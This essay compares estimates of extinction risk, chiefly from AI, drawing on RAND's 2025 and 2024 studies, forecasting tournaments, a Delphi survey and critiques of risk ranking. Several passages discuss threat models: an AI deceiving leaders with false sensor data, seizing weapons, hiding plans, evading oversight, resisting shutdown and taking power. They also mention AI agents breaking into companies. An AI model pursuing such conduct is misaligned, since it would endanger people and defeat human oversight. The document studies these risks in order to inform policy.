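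Some people who build AI now give higher figures over much shorter periods. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave AI a 1.1% chance of causing human extinction by 2050. Hubinger's figure is one person's estimate, and it drew attention partly because it was alarming, so it is weak evidence that AI experts in general have become more worried.

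## RAND's test: could AI kill everyone with nuclear weapons, pathogens or greenhouse gases?

Forecasters can estimate the probability of extinction without working out how it would happen. In 2025, three researchers at RAND, which has advised the US government on nuclear strategy since the Cold War, tried to work out how AI could cause it. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, starts from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed for AI to kill them all. One convincing scenario would disprove the hypothesis, but finding all three of their scenarios unconvincing would not prove it, because they could have missed one.

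In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American), Vermeer explains that his team asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. The team counted only total extinction, so a collapse that left a few thousand people able to rebuild the population did not qualify. It gave no probabilities, so we can't say whether it thinks the danger is greater or smaller than the 2022 tournament's superforecasters did. Forecasters often put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 between 0 and 10%, but Vermeer doubts that such numbers help governments reduce the risk.

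### Why 12,000 warheads probably fall short

The RAND team looked at three ways AI might lead to nuclear war, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government could give AI a role in nuclear decisions, an AI could deceive leaders with propaganda or false sensor data, or it could take control of the weapons without permission. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, Vermeer expects some people would survive the blast, the fallout and the nuclear winter.

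Simple arithmetic supports Vermeer's conclusion about blast. A 100-kiloton explosion knocks down most houses within about 3 kilometres, an area of about 30 square kilometres. Twelve thousand such explosions with no overlap would cover 360,000 square kilometres, or about 0.25% of the world's land. Fallout spreads much further, but Vermeer says there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. The world has about 48 million square kilometres of cropland and pasture, or 4,000 square kilometres for each warhead.

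He argues that even an AI that targeted the places with the most to burn could not produce as much soot as the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. A 2017 climate study by Charles Bardeen and colleagues assumed that fires after that impact produced 15 billion tonnes of fine soot, a hundred times as much as the largest nuclear war in the 2022 famine study. The comparison with the impact is weak evidence that people would survive, because much less soot might still kill everyone. The harvests and fish that would remain in the Southern Hemisphere are better evidence.

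The RAND team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. But it warned that humanity could still die out later, because the much smaller population left after a nuclear war would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

### Pathogens and the people they don't reach

A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. His team still judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone, and that AI could help spread them quickly around the world.

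The main obstacle to killing everyone with pathogens is that communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger. An attacker would then have to find them and kill them some other way. The RAND team thinks an AI could do this only with human helpers or with robots that could do many kinds of physical work. The helpers would be at risk from the same pathogens, and the team expects the infrastructure that AI depends on to shut down once enough people had died.

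Vermeer's article calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but the report is more cautious. In the passage The Sociable quotes, the team says it could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario but could not rule it out. The report's position seems better supported, because nobody has shown that such a combination would work and the evidence on how much AI helps with laboratory work is mixed.

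### Gases far stronger than carbon dioxide

In RAND's analysis, ordinary climate change would not cause extinction because people could move, to the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic made each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. He does not say how much warming this would cause. The warming would have to be well above 11–12°C, since high latitudes and mountains would still offer refuge at that level.

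Making so much gas secretly would be hard. In 2018 scientists reported from air measurements that emissions of CFC-11, a gas banned for destroying ozone, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, and researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Three hundred million tonnes is 23,000 times that increase. Even if an attacker stored the gas to release it all at once, a 1% leak beforehand would be 3 million tonnes. The factories would also need workers, electricity and raw materials on an enormous scale.

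The report calls deliberate release "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental. A state could build the factories without AI. The team is more confident that everyone could die in this scenario than in any other, but the scenario is weak evidence about AI because AI may add little to a danger that already exists.

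### Four capabilities, and who could supply them

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to cause extinction, and that its attempt would fail if it lacked any of them. They had an AI acting for itself in mind. In a case of misuse, a person could supply some of the four:

| Capability | Could a person supply it? |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | Yes |
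| Control of the physical systems that create the threat | A government might, but a small group probably could not |
| The ability to persuade people to help and to hide the plan | Often, at least for a while |
| The ability to continue without human support | No, but human helpers might carry on for a time |

The objective of killing everyone is the easiest requirement to meet, though few people have it. Even Aum Shinrikyo, which preached a coming apocalypse, expected its own members to survive. Governments have much better access to weapons and factories, but their leaders nearly always have goals that require other people to be alive.

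People can also keep very large secrets without AI. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons, and it then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. An extinction plot would be harder to hide because helpers who learned its purpose would have strong reasons to expose it, though persuasive AI might help an attacker deceive them.

The last capability is the hardest to replace. Human helpers would need food, fuel and protection as society collapsed, and humanity would not be extinct while they were alive. An AI that could run its own power stations and repair its own machines would not need them. It would also no longer depend on the attacker who launched it, so the misuse could become a loss of control.

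The gas scenario may not need that last capability. The Sociable lists its requirements as large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealment and the objective of extinction. Once released, the gases would keep warming the planet without anyone's help. A determined state could in principle meet all three requirements itself.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists similar abilities that AI would have to improve greatly before it could end the world: planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Several of these overlap with RAND's second and third capabilities. The list does not include running without human maintenance. Even the agents that broke into Hugging Face depended on people to power and repair the computers they ran on.

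Vermeer opposes halting AI development as a precaution. He argues that people care about AI's benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and invest in AI safety research. The first three measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI. His case against a halt is weaker than his case for those measures, because weighing AI's benefits against the risk of extinction requires some idea of how likely extinction is, and his team declined to estimate that.

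### RAND's assessment of six hazards for the US government

RAND had published a broader study a year earlier. A 2022 law required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) carried it out in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* by reviewing published research on six hazards. They considered deaths as well as damage to ecosystems, the stability of societies, and people's health and freedom, so a hazard could count as catastrophic without killing a large share of humanity.

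| Hazard | Likelihood | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Increasing |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Increasing |
| Pandemics | Natural ones will increase; little evidence on engineered ones | Increasing |
| Climate change | 2°C of warming likely; more than 4°C put at under 1% | Increasing |
| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption in about 15,000 years | Constant |
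| Asteroids and comets | One 3-kilometre object in about 10 million years | Constant or decreasing |

The last column includes an entry for AI, but Willis and colleagues say in the accompanying text that the uncertainties are too large to determine with any confidence how the risk from AI will change.

Willis and colleagues compare the hazards by how far the harm would spread and how good the evidence is. They give probabilities where they can but do not use them to rank the hazards. Nobody can calculate the decisions that would lead to a nuclear war the way astronomers calculate an asteroid's orbit, and putting both on one scale would hide that difference. Their comparison helps a government decide where it needs research and where it can already make plans, but it does not show which hazard is most likely to kill everyone.

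The 2024 assessment treats AI mainly as a risk factor. Willis and colleagues point out that AI, unlike the other five hazards, has no physical effect of its own, and compare it to "pouring gas on a fire". Of the ways AI could lead to nuclear war, they consider an unintended launch by AI the least likely. They worry more that software might wrongly report an attack, or that a government might strike first because it trusted AI to find all of its enemy's weapons. They expect AI to make dangerous molecules easier to design, but an attacker would still have to produce them. AI might worsen environmental damage if, for example, a system that maximised farm output ignored the value of forests, though it could also help people make better decisions.

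Willis and colleagues found too little evidence to conclude that these effects would cause a global catastrophe in the period they studied, and no compelling evidence that AI could take over within 30 years. They wrote before AI agents had broken into real companies, so their judgement about an AI takeover in particular may need revising.

The two RAND studies also differ on whether nuclear war could cause human extinction. The 2024 assessment says it could, through severe ecological damage, while the 2025 report found no plausible way for nuclear war to do so. Moon worked on the nuclear analysis in 2024 and co-wrote the later report. The studies may differ because the first listed possible consequences and the second required a convincing account of how everyone would die.

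RAND's researchers do not all agree about the threat from AI. The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* describes a panel at which Nidhi Kalra and Jonathan Welburn said AI was not currently an irreversible threat, while Benjamin Boudreaux and Jeff Alstott thought it did threaten humanity's future. Kalra and Boudreaux had worked on the 2024 assessment. Kalra stressed humanity's history of resilience, and Boudreaux and Alstott noted that extinction is not the only catastrophe AI could cause.

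### Whether a list of known weapons can settle the question

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, criticised the 2025 report in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It objected that Vermeer's team gave no reason why a future AI much more intelligent than people would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. The Observatory thought the team was trying to predict the plans of something far smarter than themselves.

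One commenter below the post asked for a concrete example. Another accepted that nobody can reason as a superhuman system would, but argued that a rogue AI would still have a limited set of tools, and that the Observatory should start by naming a strategy RAND had missed. Examining three scenarios cannot rule out a fourth, as RAND's own hypothesis implies. But even if an unknown weapon is possible, we don't know how likely anyone is to find it, or whether it would reach isolated people. The Observatory's objection is also weaker for misuse in the near future, when attackers would probably rely on known weapons.

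The Observatory also argued that an AI would not need to kill everyone to take power. It cited the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's population of 9 million. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it needed to cause extinction, if that were its goal. It might also weaken resistance by manipulating the media, or hire people with stolen money.

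The 0.01% figure doesn't reflect the other reasons the Dutch had to surrender. The German army had already invaded and was threatening to bomb other cities, and the Dutch could expect most of their people to survive an occupation. People who believed that surrender meant extinction might fight much longer. The commenter who asked for a missed strategy complained that the argument changed the question, since RAND had deliberately studied ways of killing everyone. Someone replied that control makes killing easier, because whoever has it can order some people to kill others or to build weapons under a false pretext. That is plausible, and it would also apply to a dictator who used AI to take power, but it doesn't explain how the AI or the dictator would gain control of the whole world.

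The Observatory did approve of the report's focus on AI's capabilities instead of its goals, since a capable system could be dangerous if its goals were wrong or if a malicious person controlled it. It also pointed out that RAND treats two of the three routes to nuclear war, deception and unauthorised control, as serious risks, even though RAND does not expect them to cause extinction.

In a failure-mode analysis published in October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki, like RAND, do not assume that even an unprecedented disaster would kill everyone. They also treat a permanent loss of human influence as a separate danger, as the Observatory does, which could develop gradually and without mass killing as institutions hand more decisions to AI.

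Sienicki and Sienicki disagree with RAND most clearly about intention. In the passage that The Sociable quotes, RAND says extinction would not be plausible in its three scenarios unless someone was trying to cause it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that catastrophic AI risk requires no explicit intention to harm humanity, because a badly specified goal or a reckless deployment could be enough. Their claim covers collapse and loss of influence as well as extinction, so the two positions are partly compatible. An unintended disaster could plausibly destroy institutions, but it is harder to see why it would also kill the last isolated communities.

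For misuse, Sienicki and Sienicki add that even a system with little autonomy can cause severe harm, so tests for autonomous behaviour could miss some dangerous systems. They suggest comparing what AI can do with society's capacity to control it:

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

Here $C_{\text{AI}}$ is the capabilities of AI that could have serious consequences, $C_{\text{control}}$ is the ability of developers, governments and other institutions to monitor and stop harmful uses, and $t$ is time. There is no agreed way to measure $C_{\text{AI}}$ or $C_{\text{control}}$, and a widening gap between them would not by itself prove that control was inadequate. To find things that researchers could measure, Geist, Meyer, Moon and colleagues (2026) derived three indicators of AI risk in *The Ecology of AI Risk* from mathematical models that ecologists use for populations and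 ecosystems.

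## Why the rankings disagree, and whether threats should be ranked at all

The Doomsday Clock, Ord's table, the 2022 tournament and RAND's 2025 report cover different outcomes and periods and divide the threats differently, so their apparently conflicting answers are to different questions.

| | Outcome | Period | Where misuse of AI falls | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday Clock | Human-made global catastrophe | None given | Under AI, and as something that worsens the other dangers | A board's judgement |
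| Ord's table | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | Mostly under pandemics, nuclear war and "other" | One person's judgement, plus natural records for natural risks |
| 2022 tournament | 10% of people dead within five years, or at most 5,000 survivors | To 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Under whatever each forecaster considered the cause | Forecasts by 169 people after months of debate |
| RAND's 2025 report | Death of every human | None given | Mostly outside the question, which concerned an AI acting for itself | Physical limits and the steps an attack would need |

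Some of the disagreement disappears when the rankings cover the same outcome. The tournament's superforecasters ranked nuclear war above AI as a cause of catastrophe but below AI as a cause of extinction, so two people who cite them for opposite rankings may both be right about what they forecast.

Different definitions cannot explain all of the disagreement. Ord counts permanent collapse and dictatorship as well as extinction, which should raise all his figures. But his figure for nuclear war is only 1.4 times the superforecasters' median for extinction, compared with 26 times for AI and over 300 times for engineered pandemics. It is hard to see why a broader definition would raise the pandemic figure so much and the nuclear one so little. Ord and the superforecasters probably also disagree about whether anyone could and would release a pathogen that ends civilisation for good.

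Psychology may also affect the rankings. James Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process* that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. That might explain some of the alarm about AI, but in a 2023 poll that asked Americans for the most likely cause of extinction, ten times as many chose nuclear war as AI.

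### Counting one pandemic twice

A ranking can list an AI-assisted pandemic under AI, biology or both. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, argues that if someone uses AI to design a virus, the direct hazard is the virus, and AI only makes it more likely. He finds it odd that such scenarios cause alarm about AI rather than about weak defences against epidemics.

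The choice can decide which threat comes first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pandemics without AI carry a 0.6% risk of extinction, AI without pandemics carries 0.7%, and AI-assisted pandemics carry 0.4%:

| Where AI-assisted pandemics go | Biology | AI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under biology | 1.0% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Under AI | 0.6% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Under both | 1.0% | 1.1% | 2.1% |

Biology ranks first in the top row and AI ranks first in the other two, although the underlying risks are the same in all three. Counting the shared risk under both biology and AI overstates the total by 0.4 points, but it is still the right method for judging a safeguard's value, because a better vaccine and a chatbot that refuses to help could each prevent the same pandemic.

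Benthall adds that if a supervirus is possible, people might eventually design one without AI, so AI may only make that happen sooner. Delaying it is still valuable if vaccines and air filters improve in the meantime.

### A worked example and its reversals

An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on the inputs. Take the superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100, which are 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered pathogens. Assume that misuse of information technology raises the nuclear risk by a quarter and makes the pathogen risk five times as large:

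$$\text{nuclear war: } 0.074\% \times 0.25 \approx 0.02 \text{ percentage points}$$

$$\text{pathogens: } 0.01\% \times (5 - 1) = 0.04 \text{ percentage points}$$

Misuse then adds about twice as much risk through biology as through nuclear war, although nuclear war started out seven times as likely to kill everyone. The increase of a quarter for nuclear war is a guess, but the fivefold increase for biology has a little support. In the 2025 survey on AI and biology, experts thought an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would become five times as likely if AI matched a top team of virologists.

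Other inputs change the order:

| Starting risks | Assumed effect of misuse | Added through nuclear war | Added through pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament medians | Nuclear up by a quarter, pathogens five times as large | 0.02 points | 0.04 points |
| Tournament medians | Nuclear up by half, pathogens three times as large | 0.04 points | 0.02 points |
| Ord's figures | Nuclear up by a quarter, pathogens up by a twentieth | 0.03 points | 0.17 points |
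| Tournament median for nuclear war, Fodor's figure for pathogens | Nuclear up by a quarter, pathogens five times as large | 0.02 points | 0.0008 points |

The order can reverse even if all the original numbers stay the same. The calculation treats the medians as the risk without misuse, but the forecasters were predicting the actual future, so they presumably allowed for some misuse already. If the medians include all the risk from misuse, removing it would cut the nuclear risk by 0.015 percentage points, from 0.074% to 0.059%, and the pathogen risk by 0.008 points, from 0.01% to 0.002%, which would put nuclear war first. Nobody has published forecasts for a world without misuse, so we cannot tell how much of that risk the medians include.

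### How much of AI's danger is misuse

The 2026 study by Saeri and colleagues comes closest to dividing AI's danger by type. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. The 272 experts, from 37 countries, took part in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming no new safeguards against AI risks and once assuming practical, cost-effective ones. These are the average chances of a catastrophe for the five risks they rated most severe:

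| Risk | No new safeguards | Practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | above 5% |

Only "weapons and cyberattacks" is entirely about misuse. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from misuse, loss of control or accident, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI-assisted bioweapon plausibly belongs in both categories. "False information" covers falsehoods that AI spreads inadvertently, and deliberate disinformation has a separate entry.

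The percentages therefore do not give a share for misuse. If the catastrophes would all happen together, the chance of at least one could be as low as 21.5%, and weapons or cyberattacks would play a part in nearly every case. Experts put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one would be at least

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 0.85$$

and weapons or cyberattacks would play a part in at most a quarter of cases. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability, and they expect the catastrophes to be correlated. The older survey that Martin used, in which war, misuse and "other" received about 40%, did ask experts to split the total, but they had little confidence in their answers.

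Neither study shows how much of the *extinction* risk comes from misuse. The Delphi study counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. Assuming practical safeguards, its experts gave environmental harm from AI the same 12% chance of catastrophe as weapons and cyberattacks. That figure is believable for financial losses, but AI's electricity use is very unlikely to cause extinction. The experts may also be more worried than most, because some volunteered and all rated only their own specialities.

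### When an argument is likelier to fail than its conclusion

Very small probabilities create a different problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a safety study which concludes that a catastrophe has a chance of one in a billion. That is the chance if the study's argument is sound. The overall chance must also allow for the possibility that it is not:

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

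Here $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ means the argument is sound. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is flawed. The second term is then one in a million. The overall risk is about a thousand times the study's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

One in a thousand is probably too low an estimate of the chance that the study is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They separate three places where an argument can fail: the general theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculations. In a famine study, these might be the physics of smoke, the assumed amount of fuel in a city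 and the computer code. If each had a 99% chance of being good enough, there would be about a 3% chance that at least one was not.

A commenter raised a similar objection to Vasco Grilo's tiny estimate for nuclear war. Even a 1% chance that Ord's figure is right would make the overall risk about 17,000 times Grilo's estimate, though still a hundredth of Ord's. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme case from particle physics. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but the chance of an error in almost any scientific argument is far higher than that.

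Ord and colleagues argue that if a risk estimate close to zero is wrong, the true risk is more likely to be higher than lower, because nearly any other value is higher. They also argue that evidence can be reassuring even though there is always some chance of error, because a second, independent argument helps. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Studies that share data or assumptions help less.

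The chance of error makes it hard to rank the smallest risks. With the same allowance for error, estimates of one in a billion and one in a trillion both become about one in a million. But this allowance does not justify a large estimate by itself, because someone still has to judge how likely the catastrophe is if the argument behind the estimate is wrong, and that is often a guess too.

### Ranking by what more effort could achieve

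For someone with money or time to spend, the size of a risk matters less than how much of it they can remove. Effective altruists often write the value of extra effort as a product:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% more resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

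The three factors on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one threat has a 1% chance of causing extinction and the world spends $10 billion a year on reducing it, while another has a 0.1% chance and gets $10 million. Suppose also that a 1% increase in spending removes 0.1% of either risk. An extra $1 million increases spending on the first threat by 0.01% and on the second by 10%. It therefore cuts the second risk by 0.001 percentage points, a hundred times as much as it would cut the first, even though the first threat is ten times as likely to cause extinction.

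The amount of attention a risk receives can also change faster than the danger it poses. When the MacArthur Foundation stopped funding nuclear arms reduction, an extra dollar from anyone else probably became more useful, whether or not war had become more likely. Part of the case for working on misuse similarly rests on neglect, because few people may be checking whether an AI tool weakens a missile-warning system, even though thousands work on nuclear policy.

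Tractability is the hardest factor to estimate. In the Delphi study, experts estimated that practical safeguards would cut the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by 9 percentage points and from misalignment by 8. These reductions might mean that experts consider the risks easy to reduce, or only that higher initial estimates leave more room for a drop. Saeri and colleagues say their design cannot distinguish the two explanations, and they did not ask which safeguards would work.

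Judgements about tractability can also rule out options too early. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that writers on existential risk often dismiss bans on dangerous technology as infeasible without much analysis. It gives the counterexample of weather modification, which the United States used to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War. A 1976 convention against hostile uses seems to have curtailed further research. Governments may have found that ban easy because the weapon was not very useful, whereas AI is worth a great deal to its owners. The example still shows that people should examine a ban before calling it infeasible.

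### Separate threats or shared weaknesses

Kemp, who led the work on *Climate Endgame*, and Cremer also object to ranking separate threats. They argue that disasters depend on how a hazard interacts with a society's weaknesses. A moderate volcanic eruption near critical infrastructure could do enormous damage, while a larger one elsewhere might not. They would ask how much a given event or process raises the overall likelihood of extinction in the world as it is, and by what routes. They warn that researchers who look for one hazard that kills everyone "will end up writing science fiction". They think such a search favours speculative threats such as AI, because there is less evidence to rule out a complete story of how those threats would cause extinction.

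This objection suits information technology well, since most of the ways misuse could cause mass death are indirect. A list with separate rows for AI and pandemics may not show that the same weak hospital system makes both worse. But a government with £100 million still has to choose between grid repairs, vaccine factories and AI safeguards, and it can rank them by how much each reduces the total risk. Ord's measure for risk factors addresses almost the same question that Cremer and Kemp prefer to ask, though Ord does not apply it in his table. Interactions also count towards extinction risk only if they could kill everyone, however many systems fail.

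Their criticism of expected value is harder to answer. If the future could hold an astronomical number of people, a tiny reduction in extinction risk can outweigh any benefit to people now alive, even when the probability is very uncertain. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. Cremer and Kemp consider this an evasion because it leaves open what to do about risks that really are tiny. The worked example can partly avoid the problem by counting only the 8.3 billion people alive today. An extra 0.04 percentage points of extinction risk would then mean an expected loss of about 3.3 million lives. That is a good reason to act if the 0.04 is roughly right, but that figure is invented, so the estimate of lives lost is no more reliable.

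### Whether the probabilities are worth using

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone's estimates are even roughly right. Forecasters can't rely on past cases, because nothing like extinction by AI has happened. They also have no reliable theory for calculating the risk, as they do for asteroids. That leaves personal judgement, which varied widely in the tournament. The upper quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction by AI at 12% or more, while the lower quarter of superforecasters put it close to zero.

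A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence that they can estimate the probability of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to show which forecaster was better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of such estimates and should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

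*Big Bang, Low Bar* gives the best reply to this. It compares the problem with the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers had no large statistical trials behind their warning. Decision-makers often have to use rough expert judgements because doing nothing is also a choice. Doubt about the numbers also applies to arguments both for and against restricting AI. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how they could be confident that restrictions on AI would probably *increase* existential risk if the forecasts are so unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor do say that people who want to restrict others' freedom should carry the burden of proof, which is a view about politics as much as about probability.

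A ranking also needs less precision than a probability. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, point out that to set priorities it may be enough to know which of two disasters is more likely. This works when the estimates are far apart. In Ord's table, the risk from AI is 100,000 times the risk from asteroids and comets, and it would still be 500 times as high with Fodor's much lower figure for AI. A ranking of AI against nuclear war is unreliable, because the superforecasters' extinction figures for the two differ only fivefold, while the AI experts' figure for AI differs from the superforecasters' by a factor of nearly eight.

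### Better methods and when to use them

Some estimates are poor because of the methods used to make them, and better methods could improve them. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They judged each method on how rigorous it was, how it handled uncertainty, how easily a small research group could use it and how useful its results were. No method was best on all four criteria. They also found that researchers often repeated estimates from badly applied methods when better estimates existed.

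The same method can give very different answers. Two groups of scientists estimated the chance that research on modified influenza viruses would cause a pandemic by multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape control. Their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. Beard and colleagues want more use of structured surveys such as Delphi studies. The later study by Saeri and colleagues only partly supports that proposal. Its experts could learn from one another, but its categories overlapped, which still made it impossible to calculate a share for misuse.

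Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* that the methods with the most reliable and useful results tend to be the hardest to use. He argues that estimating a probability is worth the work only if the estimate could change a decision. A measure that reduces a risk and has no drawbacks is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. Few measures have no drawbacks, but some come close. Keeping missile sensors separate, for instance, is sensible whether the yearly chance of nuclear war is 1% or 0.1%. Beard and colleagues are right that harder choices, such as whether to fund research that could produce both a vaccine and a weapon, need numbers.

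### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics think the discussion itself is harmful because it draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and fraud. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

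Headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely.

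Warnings about extinction may not be very effective for campaigners. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. Several of them work for organisations that campaign on AI or study AI policy, so they have a professional interest in which messages succeed.

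The experiments are good evidence against the idea that a reader has a fixed amount of worry to share out, but weaker evidence about institutions. Hoes and Gilardi measured people's ratings shortly after they read a few headlines, and did not follow what legislators or funders did. A parliamentary committee has limited hearings and a foundation has a limited budget, so time or money spent on extinction may come directly from work on fraud or discrimination.
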